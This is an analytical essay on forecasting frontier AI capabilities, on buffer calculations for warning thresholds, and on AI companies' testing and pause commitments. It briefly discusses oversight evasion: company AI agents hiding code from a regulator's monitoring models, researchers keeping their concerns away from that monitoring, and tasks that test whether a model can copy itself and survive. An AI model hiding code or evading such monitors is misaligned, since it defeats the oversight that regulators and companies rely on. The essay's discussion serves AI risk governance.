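The best-scored forecasts of AI hacking ability come from a survey described in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). Between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, 421 people answered it. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, was 62% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 82%. The best score was 35% when they answered, so they expected a gain of 27 points, and the actual gain was 47. Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecast of 66% was nearly as far off.

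Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents left and found two likely reasons for the miss. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The second group were partly forecasting what companies would disclose, which is a problem for any question that depends on published results.

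The same people predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in hacking, 65% for the same rise in models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26 (0.16, 0.12 and 0.49 respectively), slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

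Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the largest error was on the most dangerous ability. Epoch AI attributed it mainly to forecasters underestimating how much models could help non-experts. However, OpenAI judged these outcomes itself, and a company can change its own scale. For example, respondents had given a 40% chance to a higher rating for persuasion, but nobody could score that forecast because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

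### General abilities

AI Digest's respondents did better on most general benchmarks. The last column shows how often their 80% intervals contained the outcome.

| Best result by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
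| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

After first publishing its analysis, Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result upward from 66.3%, so the interval figure for that test may be slightly out of date. Only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

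The FrontierMath forecast was accurate in large part because of its timing. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best score on the test from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. People predicted the year's progress much better once they had seen o3, but a gate on training needs forecasts made before such a model appears.

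LEAP's members have been further off. In the eighth round, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, they predicted the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

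At the old seven-month doubling time, 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 3.5 hours by the end of December, almost exactly what the superforecasters predicted. The 131-day doubling time METR had published in January would give nearly 6 hours. The panel seems to have expected progress to return to its long-run pace.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggested reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. That rule was made in hindsight, and it is too imprecise to gate training or release because a dangerous ability could appear in the next model or the one after that.

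Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best model had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a top score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The largest misses were about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or contribute substantially to a solution, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, but wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved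 one in September.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, so choosing one group over the other would not clearly have helped.

### Two forecasts that aged quickly

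In January 2026, Cotra, who had placed third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40. The longest time horizon measured at the time was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she raised her estimate in case the recent, faster pace continued.

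In February, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This was still below her year-end forecast, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and ten months of the year remained. In March she guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, more than two and a half times her earlier 80th percentile. She also doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure it, so perhaps nobody will be able to score either forecast properly.

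The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published every revision of its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only a slight further change and somewhat more confidence in the group's model.

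Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Under the most aggressive version of their model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All six authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the six, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

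The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which itself has a wide range. Lifland and colleagues' methods also disagree by more than a year. Their full model, restricted to futures that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027, while one simple extrapolation gives mid-2028. They could not settle on why the model had been wrong. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's findings, from Paul Christiano's view that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months to the views of many skeptics.

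### Direction, size and confidence

Most of the misses in this record were underestimates, but forecasters have also overestimated progress. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* early in 2026, it found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The speedup of AI research was among the areas that lagged. By November, the group estimated that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. A company that had lowered its forecasts after the first assessment would then have underestimated the speedup.

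People tend to discuss forecasts about milestones that have already arrived, which exaggerates how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. Suppose forecasters give each of ten milestones a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2030. If they are perfectly calibrated, about two will arrive by the end of 2026. A writer who reviews the forecasts then will find about two milestones that arrived years before the median date and none that arrived late, because none can be late until 2030.

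Part of Todd's evidence has this weakness. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for December 2026 that models passed in April is certainly too low. A forecast that models have not yet reached can't be judged until December 31, and may turn out to be too high. AI Digest avoided the problem by scoring every benchmark on the same date. Of its five median forecasts, two were well below the outcome, one was above it and two were very close. These forecasts were less biased than Todd's examples, though progress may also have been harder to predict in 2026 than in 2025.

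The errors vary widely in size. Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead typically missed by 10 or 20 points. The median forecast for the virology test was about five years too late, and the researchers' median for unsolved mathematics was apparently nearly three decades too late. The virology and mathematics questions asked when AI would first succeed, and forecasters had no trend in earlier scores to extrapolate.

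The 80% intervals in AI Digest's survey contained the benchmark outcomes between 70% and 87% of the time, which is respectable. Todd counted three outcomes inside the stated intervals and two outside, both because progress was faster than expected. But an 80% interval normally leaves a 10% chance of a higher result. A company that can accept only a 2% risk of a higher result needs the 98th percentile, and few forecasters have given one that anyone could check. The AI Futures model produced a full distribution, and METR's estimate fell in its top 4%.

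### AI systems as forecasters

Surveying a panel of people takes weeks, and the panelists soon tire of answering questions. AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions a day, but their forecasts are useful only if they are accurate enough. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, the main test of that accuracy. It uses a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best models.

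In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that there was no longer a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the top systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

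The institute acknowledged a weakness in the comparison, which is that the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024 and the institute estimates statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

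A more serious objection for gating is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and the systems can see the current price. Good Judgment pointed to the institute's own earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price. A system can forecast well by copying a good price, but no busy market exists for whether a company's next model could help a novice make a virus. An AI forecaster would have to reach its own judgment on that question, which ForecastBench tests much less.

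The Forecasting Research Institute has nevertheless started to use AI for such questions. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts. Each week, four leading models from different families search the web, read sources and submit probabilities, and the institute publishes the median. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave the first results for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity: 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. LEAP's experts had given 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

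The models also estimated how the risk depends on AI progress. If the best score on a general capability index six months later matched the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the forecast risk by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high. This conditional estimate is closer to what gating requires than a single figure for the whole world, but it still isn't about any particular training run.

The four models disagreed widely. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%. If a regulator set a limit between those figures, whether the forecast exceeded it would depend on which model the regulator used.

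### Letting AI forecasts trigger a pause

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, June 2026) proposes basing regulation on such probabilities. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems on different frontier models. The systems would have read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company carried on as planned.

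If the probability passed a set limit, the company would have to pause frontier development while people audited its work. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck wanted questions as exact as a betting contract. One example is whether, if OpenAI releases GPT-7 by a given date without stronger biological safeguards, an AI-assisted biological incident with the model as a substantial cause will kill at least a million people by June 1, 2029.

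The best argument for the plan is that outsiders forecast with old information. When LEAP's members began predicting the 80% time horizon on April 20, 2026, Anthropic already had the model that would pass the public's median forecast, and METR published its measurement 18 days later. METR also needed Anthropic's internal data to see how much progress there had sped up. A forecaster with inside access would have known both facts earlier. It could also update its estimates constantly and cover dangers that nobody has a good test for. Because an outside agency would run the system, the company could not lower an inconvenient estimate from 2.1% to 1.9%.

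Abaluck would first require the systems to outperform people with public information at predicting things that happen often, such as release dates, unreleased models' scores on biology tests and security incidents short of disaster. Until the systems proved as good as superforecasters, the agency would supplement their forecasts with human ones.

Companies might manipulate the forecasts, since a company facing a shutdown has a strong reason to hide evidence. Abaluck proposed audits, large fines and criminal penalties. But researchers who know that a regulator's AI reads their notes could make them sound reassuring without breaking any law, and discuss their worries aloud instead. The company's own AI agents might also hide code, which Abaluck thought nobody could entirely prevent. The forecasting systems would also run on models from the few companies they were judging. Abaluck suggested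 using models from several developers and keeping the choice secret, but with so few developers, secrecy would do little to hide which models were used.

Using several AI models also helps less than it seems to, because they are trained on much the same text and draw on the same news. Averaging four forecasts halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With errors that correlated, close agreement between the models would be weak evidence that they were right.

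Constant updating also creates false alarms. If random variation gave each weekly forecast a 1% chance of crossing the limit, independently of the others, a safe company would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring several high forecasts in a row would prevent most of these, but it would also delay real warnings.

The hardest problem is that there are almost no catastrophes to score forecasts against. Confirming with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below AIRO's 0.01% would take about 30,000 years of observation without a catastrophe. Accuracy on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence of accuracy on catastrophic risks. AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but they were 20 points too low on hacking and gave less than even odds to the actual outcome for OpenAI's biology rating.

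Abaluck also did not specify where to set the limit, except to call for immediate action if the chance of human extinction within a year exceeded 10%. AIRO's 12-month forecast for a lesser catastrophe is a thousandth of that, so it would not trigger action at Abaluck's figure. The cost-loss rule would justify a much lower limit, but the decision would then depend on differences between tiny probabilities that nobody can check.

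AI companies could more safely use capability forecasts to trigger extra testing than to trigger a pause. If forecasters with inside access gave a 20% chance that the next checkpoint would pass a hacking threshold, the company could test that checkpoint thoroughly and find out within weeks whether it did. A false alarm would do little harm, and each test would add to the forecasters' track record.

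## How large a buffer the known errors require

Forecasts can help a company decide when to test, but the company also has to decide which test result should make it act. That result has to be well below the red line, because the test may underestimate the model's capability, the model will keep improving, and safeguards take time to build. The company can roughly estimate the size of each problem and work backwards from the red line to a warning threshold.

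### From a red line to a warning threshold

On a scale where progress is roughly exponential, such as time horizon, each allowance is a factor to divide by. If R is the red line, the warning threshold W is

W = R / (m · e · p · g₁ · g₂)

The five factors are:

- m, for measurement error: how far the model's true level may be above the measured one;
- e, for imperfect elicitation: how much more a determined user could get out of the same model than the testers did;
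- p, for post-training and tools that someone adds after the test;
- g₁, for growth between one test and the next;
- g₂, for growth while the company builds safeguards.

If ability doubles every d months, growth over t months is 2^(t/d).

The right value of e depends on the danger. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) says the company's tests must allow for outsiders who may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does. So e might be close to 1 for AI research and well above 1 for hacking.

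The factor p partly overlaps with the two growth factors. Trend lines follow newly released models, which already include their developers' latest post-training and tools. A company that takes its growth rate from such a trend and then adds a full allowance for its own future improvements counts those improvements twice. If the company uses a trend, p only needs to cover what other people could add to the tested model, for example after stealing it.

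### When to multiply the factors

The buffer has to cover the product of all the growth factors, because they describe expected progress. Multiplying the errors together as well is necessary only to cover the worst case, in which every error is at its limit and in the dangerous direction. If the errors are independent, that case is unlikely, and a smaller allowance for error gives about the same protection.

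Take two errors in a time horizon. METR (2026) reported in January that the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the best estimate, mainly because there were few long tasks. By coincidence, 2.3 is also the factor by which horizons would shift in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis if METR's human times had a large systematic error. The worst case is 2.3 × 2.3, or 5.3. For independent errors, the usual method is to add the squares of the logarithms and take the square root, which gives

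exp(√((ln 2.3)² + (ln 2.3)²)) ≈ 3.2

This simplifies by treating both figures as equally strict limits, when the second describes a possible error and nobody has estimated how likely it is.

Random errors in individual tasks matter much less than errors that affect every task in the same direction, because overestimates of some tasks' lengths partly cancel underestimates of others. When ErnestScribbler allowed for random uncertainty in the human times, the intervals for the models' horizons became only 14% wider.

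Errors can also have a common cause. A new training method could speed up progress, make the testers' software outdated and push the model towards the top of the test, where measurement is least precise. The company would then need a buffer as large as the full product. If it can accept only a 2% risk of a crossing, it should have some evidence that its errors are independent before it uses the smaller buffer.

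### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company sets a red line at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. Nobody has shown that this level is dangerous, so the example only illustrates the method. The company tests every three months and needs six months to build its safeguards. It uses 2.3 for measurement error and sets e and p to 1, which is generous. The table gives the result for a doubling time of 3.6 months, which matches the recent tenfold growth a year, and for the older doubling time of seven months.

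| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | 160 hours | 160 hours |
| Measurement error | ÷ 2.3 | ÷ 2.3 |
| Three months between tests | ÷ 1.8 | ÷ 1.3 |
| Warning threshold without time for safeguards | 39 hours | 52 hours |
| Six months to build safeguards | ÷ 3.2 | ÷ 1.8 |
| Warning threshold with time for safeguards | 12 hours | 29 hours |

An example shows why the threshold has to be so low at the faster pace. A model that measures just under 12 hours, too low to trigger the alarm, could have a true horizon of 28 hours. By the next test, three months later, the company's best model could be at 50 hours. The alarm would then go off and the company would start building safeguards. When they are ready six months later, its best model would be at 160 hours.

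Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours when METR measured it in early 2026. Under these assumptions, a company with that model should have started building its safeguards then. At the slower pace, it could have waited until about November, when a time horizon of 12 hours in February would have grown to 29 hours.

The buffer needs to include the six months for building safeguards only if the company plans to keep improving its models during that time. If it is willing to pause at the threshold, it can set the threshold at 39 hours, but the pause may then last six months. A lower threshold lets the company avoid a pause by starting work on the safeguards earlier.

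Only the 12-hour threshold would have been usable at the time, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Even at 12 hours, a measurement factor of 2.3 is too small. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, or 5.5 times the best estimate. A factor of 5.5 lowers the warning threshold to about 5 hours, roughly where Opus 4.5 was in late 2025. Doublings of task length are also not equally hard for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found, and most of the doublings between 12 and 160 hours lie beyond the longest tasks in their data.

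No warning threshold is useful for safeguards that take years to build. If security against a foreign state takes three years, ability would double ten times in that period at the faster pace, so the warning threshold would be a little over two minutes. Models passed that level around the time of GPT-4.

### The buffers that companies have published

Of the company documents discussed here, only Anthropic's 2023 policy specifies the size of the buffer. The company set it at sixfold in effective compute, larger than the fourfold step between tests, so that training could continue safely during the tests. A model that narrowly missed the alarm at one test could have four times the effective compute by the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 before the red line.

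How long that margin would last depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses ninefold growth in effective compute a year as an example. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about eight months and the remaining factor of 1.5 a little over two. Two months may be enough to finish a set of tests. It is not enough to build new safeguards, but Anthropic planned to pause training while it built them. The policy included no separate allowance for measurement error or elicitation. Anthropic expected that more dangerous models might need a test after every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer to allow for better post-training.

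The company also had to turn the sixfold buffer into a test score. For autonomous abilities, it gave five sample tasks and aimed for tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought developers could probably raise a 10% success rate a great deal. A model that passed half of the tasks would set off the alarm. Anthropic said this 50% threshold was how it put the buffer into practice, but did not explain why a model at that score would be a factor of six short of the red line.

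A year later, Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer because, according to the changelog in its current policy, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Anthropic replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results, and with a requirement to show that models were far enough from each threshold. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, used the phrase "sufficiently far away". Version 3.4 has no numerical buffer.

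Google DeepMind (2024) took a similar approach in its first framework. It aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to set the pass mark for its "early warning evaluations" so that they would flag a model that might reach a red line before the next round of tests. By Anthropic's reasoning, a sixfold gap between tests requires a buffer of more than sixfold. Google DeepMind promised an "adequate safety buffer" but didn't specify its size.

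The 2026 version keeps this idea under the name "alert thresholds". Google can base them on test results, expert judgment and other evidence. If faster progress makes the buffer too small, it can test more often or move the thresholds. Its description of the process still doesn't give the buffer's size or a way to calculate it.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, would at least let outsiders see the buffer and argue about its size. For each danger, a company would publish its best estimate of what a model at the red line would score, and a lower score below which it is confident that a model has not reached the red line. The buffer is the distance between the two, and METR left both scores for companies to fill in. METR also wanted companies to write a case, before each increase in scale, that the next model would stay below the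 red line unless the safeguards were ready, and to have a third party approve it.

Fully deriving the buffer also requires a number for the risk the company is willing to accept, because that determines how much of the possible error the buffer has to cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It recommended safety margins in thresholds because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. But every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe" or "acceptable".

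### Wide buffers and narrow ones

At the faster pace, the buffer in the illustrative calculation is a factor of 13 (160 divided by 12), or 3.7 doublings. If the measurements were accurate and progress then slowed to a doubling every seven months, the alarm would go off 26 months before any model reached the red line. During those months, the company would be paying for safeguards against a danger that had not arrived, and critics inside and outside the company would say the threshold was wrong.

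Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for hacking but not the red line, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents. The alert came before the red line, as it should with a buffer. But under Google's framework, the response to an alert can include moving the alert threshold, provided that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the red line.

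Anthropic's first policy also let the company replace a test that was too cautious, meaning one with a buffer of more than 6x. The company later admitted that it could not confidently predict the size of its buffers, so it would have had trouble showing that any test met this definition.

A company can have good reasons to move a threshold. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3. In the illustrative calculation, that improvement alone would raise the threshold from 20 hours to 39, not counting time for safeguards. If a company had published its calculation beforehand, outsiders could check which factor had changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell this from legitimate changes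 unless companies record and explain them. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that the company would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A narrow buffer causes fewer arguments, but a single release can skip past it. Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. A company with a warning threshold at 6 hours and a red line at 11 would have had no warning before a model crossed the red line. The intervals are wide, so the true jump may have been smaller. Still, the measured increase was a factor of 2.4, and the illustrative calculation allows only 1.8 for three months of growth. Using 2.4 instead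 would lower the 39-hour threshold to 29 hours.

Estimates of the growth rate can go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend. If a company needs nine months in total to cover the gap between tests and the time to prepare safeguards, the change in AISI's estimate would have raised its growth allowance from a factor of 2.2 to 3.8, so a threshold that looked cautious in November would have been too high by February.

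The right buffer width also depends on what the company must do when the alarm goes off. Starting work on safeguards a year early is fairly cheap, and much of the work will be useful anyway, while stopping training a year early is very expensive. The company could therefore use both thresholds from the calculation, starting work on safeguards at 12 hours and stopping training at 39 hours if the safeguards are not ready. Google moved in this direction in April 2026, when it added "Tracked Capability Levels", lower levels of danger that call for proportionate safeguards. Anthropic also mentions in its current policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with less demanding safeguards.

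### Precursor abilities

A warning threshold can be a lower score on the same test or a different ability that a model needs before it can do the dangerous thing. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), which summarizes two papers by the AI safety organization, calls these precursors "but for" skills because the harmful act would be impossible without them. Apollo arranged them in zones that lead from basic skills to the red line. It wanted developers to tell government AI institutes about each precursor as soon as they found it, and the institutes to alert one another. It also proposed using precursors as finer-grained triggers for developers' own commitments.

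Precursors are most useful when the dangerous act has many steps. In the earlier example of an attack with 20 steps and no retries, a red line at a 36% chance of completing the attack corresponds to 95% success per step. A warning threshold at half that chance, 18%, corresponds to about 92% per step, only three percentage points below the red line. A threshold of 80% on the individual steps would trigger much earlier, when the chance of completing the whole attack was still about 1%, too low for a test of the full task to show much.

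Precursor tasks are also shorter, so testers can run more of them and measure the results more precisely. METR's template uses such tasks to rule out a dangerous ability under two conditions. A model that can't do the task must be very unlikely to have the ability, and the model being tested must still fail the task after the kind of effort a malicious person with full access to it might make, including fine-tuning and better tools.

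Once a model has the precursor, however, the company knows only that one obstacle is gone. An alarm tied to written virology questions would have gone off by early 2025, before models gave novices any clear advantage in the laboratory, and nobody could have said how early the alarm was. The company therefore can't set the buffer's size from the precursor alone, and has to estimate separately how far the model still is from the capability itself.

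A more serious objection is that abilities may not always appear in the same order, because a model's skills depend on its training. For example, reinforcement learning on math problems made one of Cheng and colleagues' models worse at using software tools. If a company had chosen tool use as the precursor because earlier models had always acquired it first, a new training method could reverse the order, and a model could gain the ability the company was watching for without triggering the alarm.

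This objection is weaker for skills that the harmful act logically requires, such as the individual steps of an attack. But even those skills are usually necessary for only one route to the harm. An AI agent that cannot write code to exploit a security flaw might buy the code or get it from a person. A company would need precursors for every plausible route, and it could check them against each new family of models. A single model with the dangerous ability but without the supposed precursor would show that failing the precursor test does not prove that a model is safe. Meanwhile, the company would still need to run some tests of the complete task, even while it expects every model to fail them.

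Precursors can also turn out to matter less than a company thought. In 2023, Anthropic chose its autonomy tasks as simpler versions of what a model would need to do to copy itself and survive in the real world. If a model had passed them, Anthropic would have had to apply stronger safeguards. In October 2024, it decided that abilities at that level did not justify those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint, so that when a model passes, the company runs further tests and speeds up its preparations.

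## Frequent testing instead of forecasting: the record of companies and governments

Companies need buffers partly because models keep improving between tests. A company that tests more often can use a smaller buffer, and some supporters of if-then commitments see frequent testing as a way to avoid forecasting dangerous abilities altogether. The leading AI companies have relied mainly on tests since 2023, so there is now a record to judge the idea by.

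### The case for testing, and the reply

Many disputes about AI policy stem from different intuitions about how fast AI will progress. Painter argued in 2025 that if-then commitments let people "sidestep that debate", because the tests will show who was right and the company will already have decided what to do.

Testing also avoids many of the errors that spoil forecasts. Testers examine the finished model, so they don't have to guess how post-training will change it. Regular testing also limits how long a new ability can go unnoticed. If a company tests every three months and an ability appears at a random time, a test that can detect the ability will find it about six weeks later on average.

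Frequent testing shortens the forecast a company needs, but the company still has to estimate how much its models could improve before the next test. That is easier than predicting the result of a nine-month training run, but no testing schedule gives enough notice for slow preparations, such as security measures that take three to five years to build.

A company also has to create a dangerous model before it can test one. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. After the security incident involving Hugging Face, it stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It checked each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run with tools. It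 estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

Safe testing therefore requires some safeguards to be in place before the first test. Someone has to judge beforehand how dangerous the model might be, and that judgment is a rough forecast.

### Scheduling tests by time or by computing power

A company can test at fixed intervals, or whenever effective compute has grown by a fixed factor. Only the second schedule leads to more frequent tests when effective compute grows faster. In Anthropic's example, ninefold growth in effective compute a year is a normal pace, and 81-fold growth is twice that pace.

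| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in three months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Growth in six months | 3 times | 9 times |
| Time to grow twofold | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Time to grow fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to grow sixfold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

With a test every six months, the faster pace triples the growth that can occur between tests. A rule that requires a test after each fourfold growth in effective compute adjusts automatically, because the tests come twice as often. But effective compute is hard to measure, since the company has to convert each improvement in training methods into an equivalent amount of computing power. Better software or a little fine-tuning can also add a lot of ability while barely changing the total, and tests at fixed intervals catch those improvements.

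Anthropic's 2023 policy required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced its teams to spend their time running tests instead of improving them. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late to allow better elicitation.

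Testing can be too frequent. A company that runs weak tests every month may learn less than one that runs thorough tests twice a year, and the most informative human trials on biological risk cannot fit into a monthly schedule.

### What the companies promise in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months but sets no testing schedule. The company must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis can come up to 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks. Employees may therefore be using the model before outsiders learn anything about it.

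Forecasts have a formal role in one of Anthropic's thresholds, the one for automated AI research. Its wording includes "observe or expect", so the company can count the threshold as met based on progress it expects but has not yet observed.

OpenAI's first framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 version applies to any new deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, so OpenAI uses a rough forecast to decide which deployments get a full assessment. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

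Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, relies on the alert thresholds described in the previous section. To set these thresholds correctly, staff have to estimate how far a model could advance before the next round of tests, but the framework doesn't require them to publish that estimate.

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied described major steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It was often unclear who would make the final decision. An outsider who knew every test result would still have trouble predicting what such a company would do.

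### The weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy was firmer. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

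Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy itself, Anthropic argued at greater length that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

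The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their protections.

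Both promises depend on forecasting what other companies will build, which is harder than forecasting one's own models. The first may never apply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies were "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it has not committed to doing so.

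According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Critics pointed out that the earlier policy had not made the pause depend on competitors' behavior. Anthropic's reasoning about competition may be correct, but the same reasoning was available in 2023. A promise to pause offers little protection if it lasts only until competition gets intense, because competition is likely to be most intense when models approach a red line.

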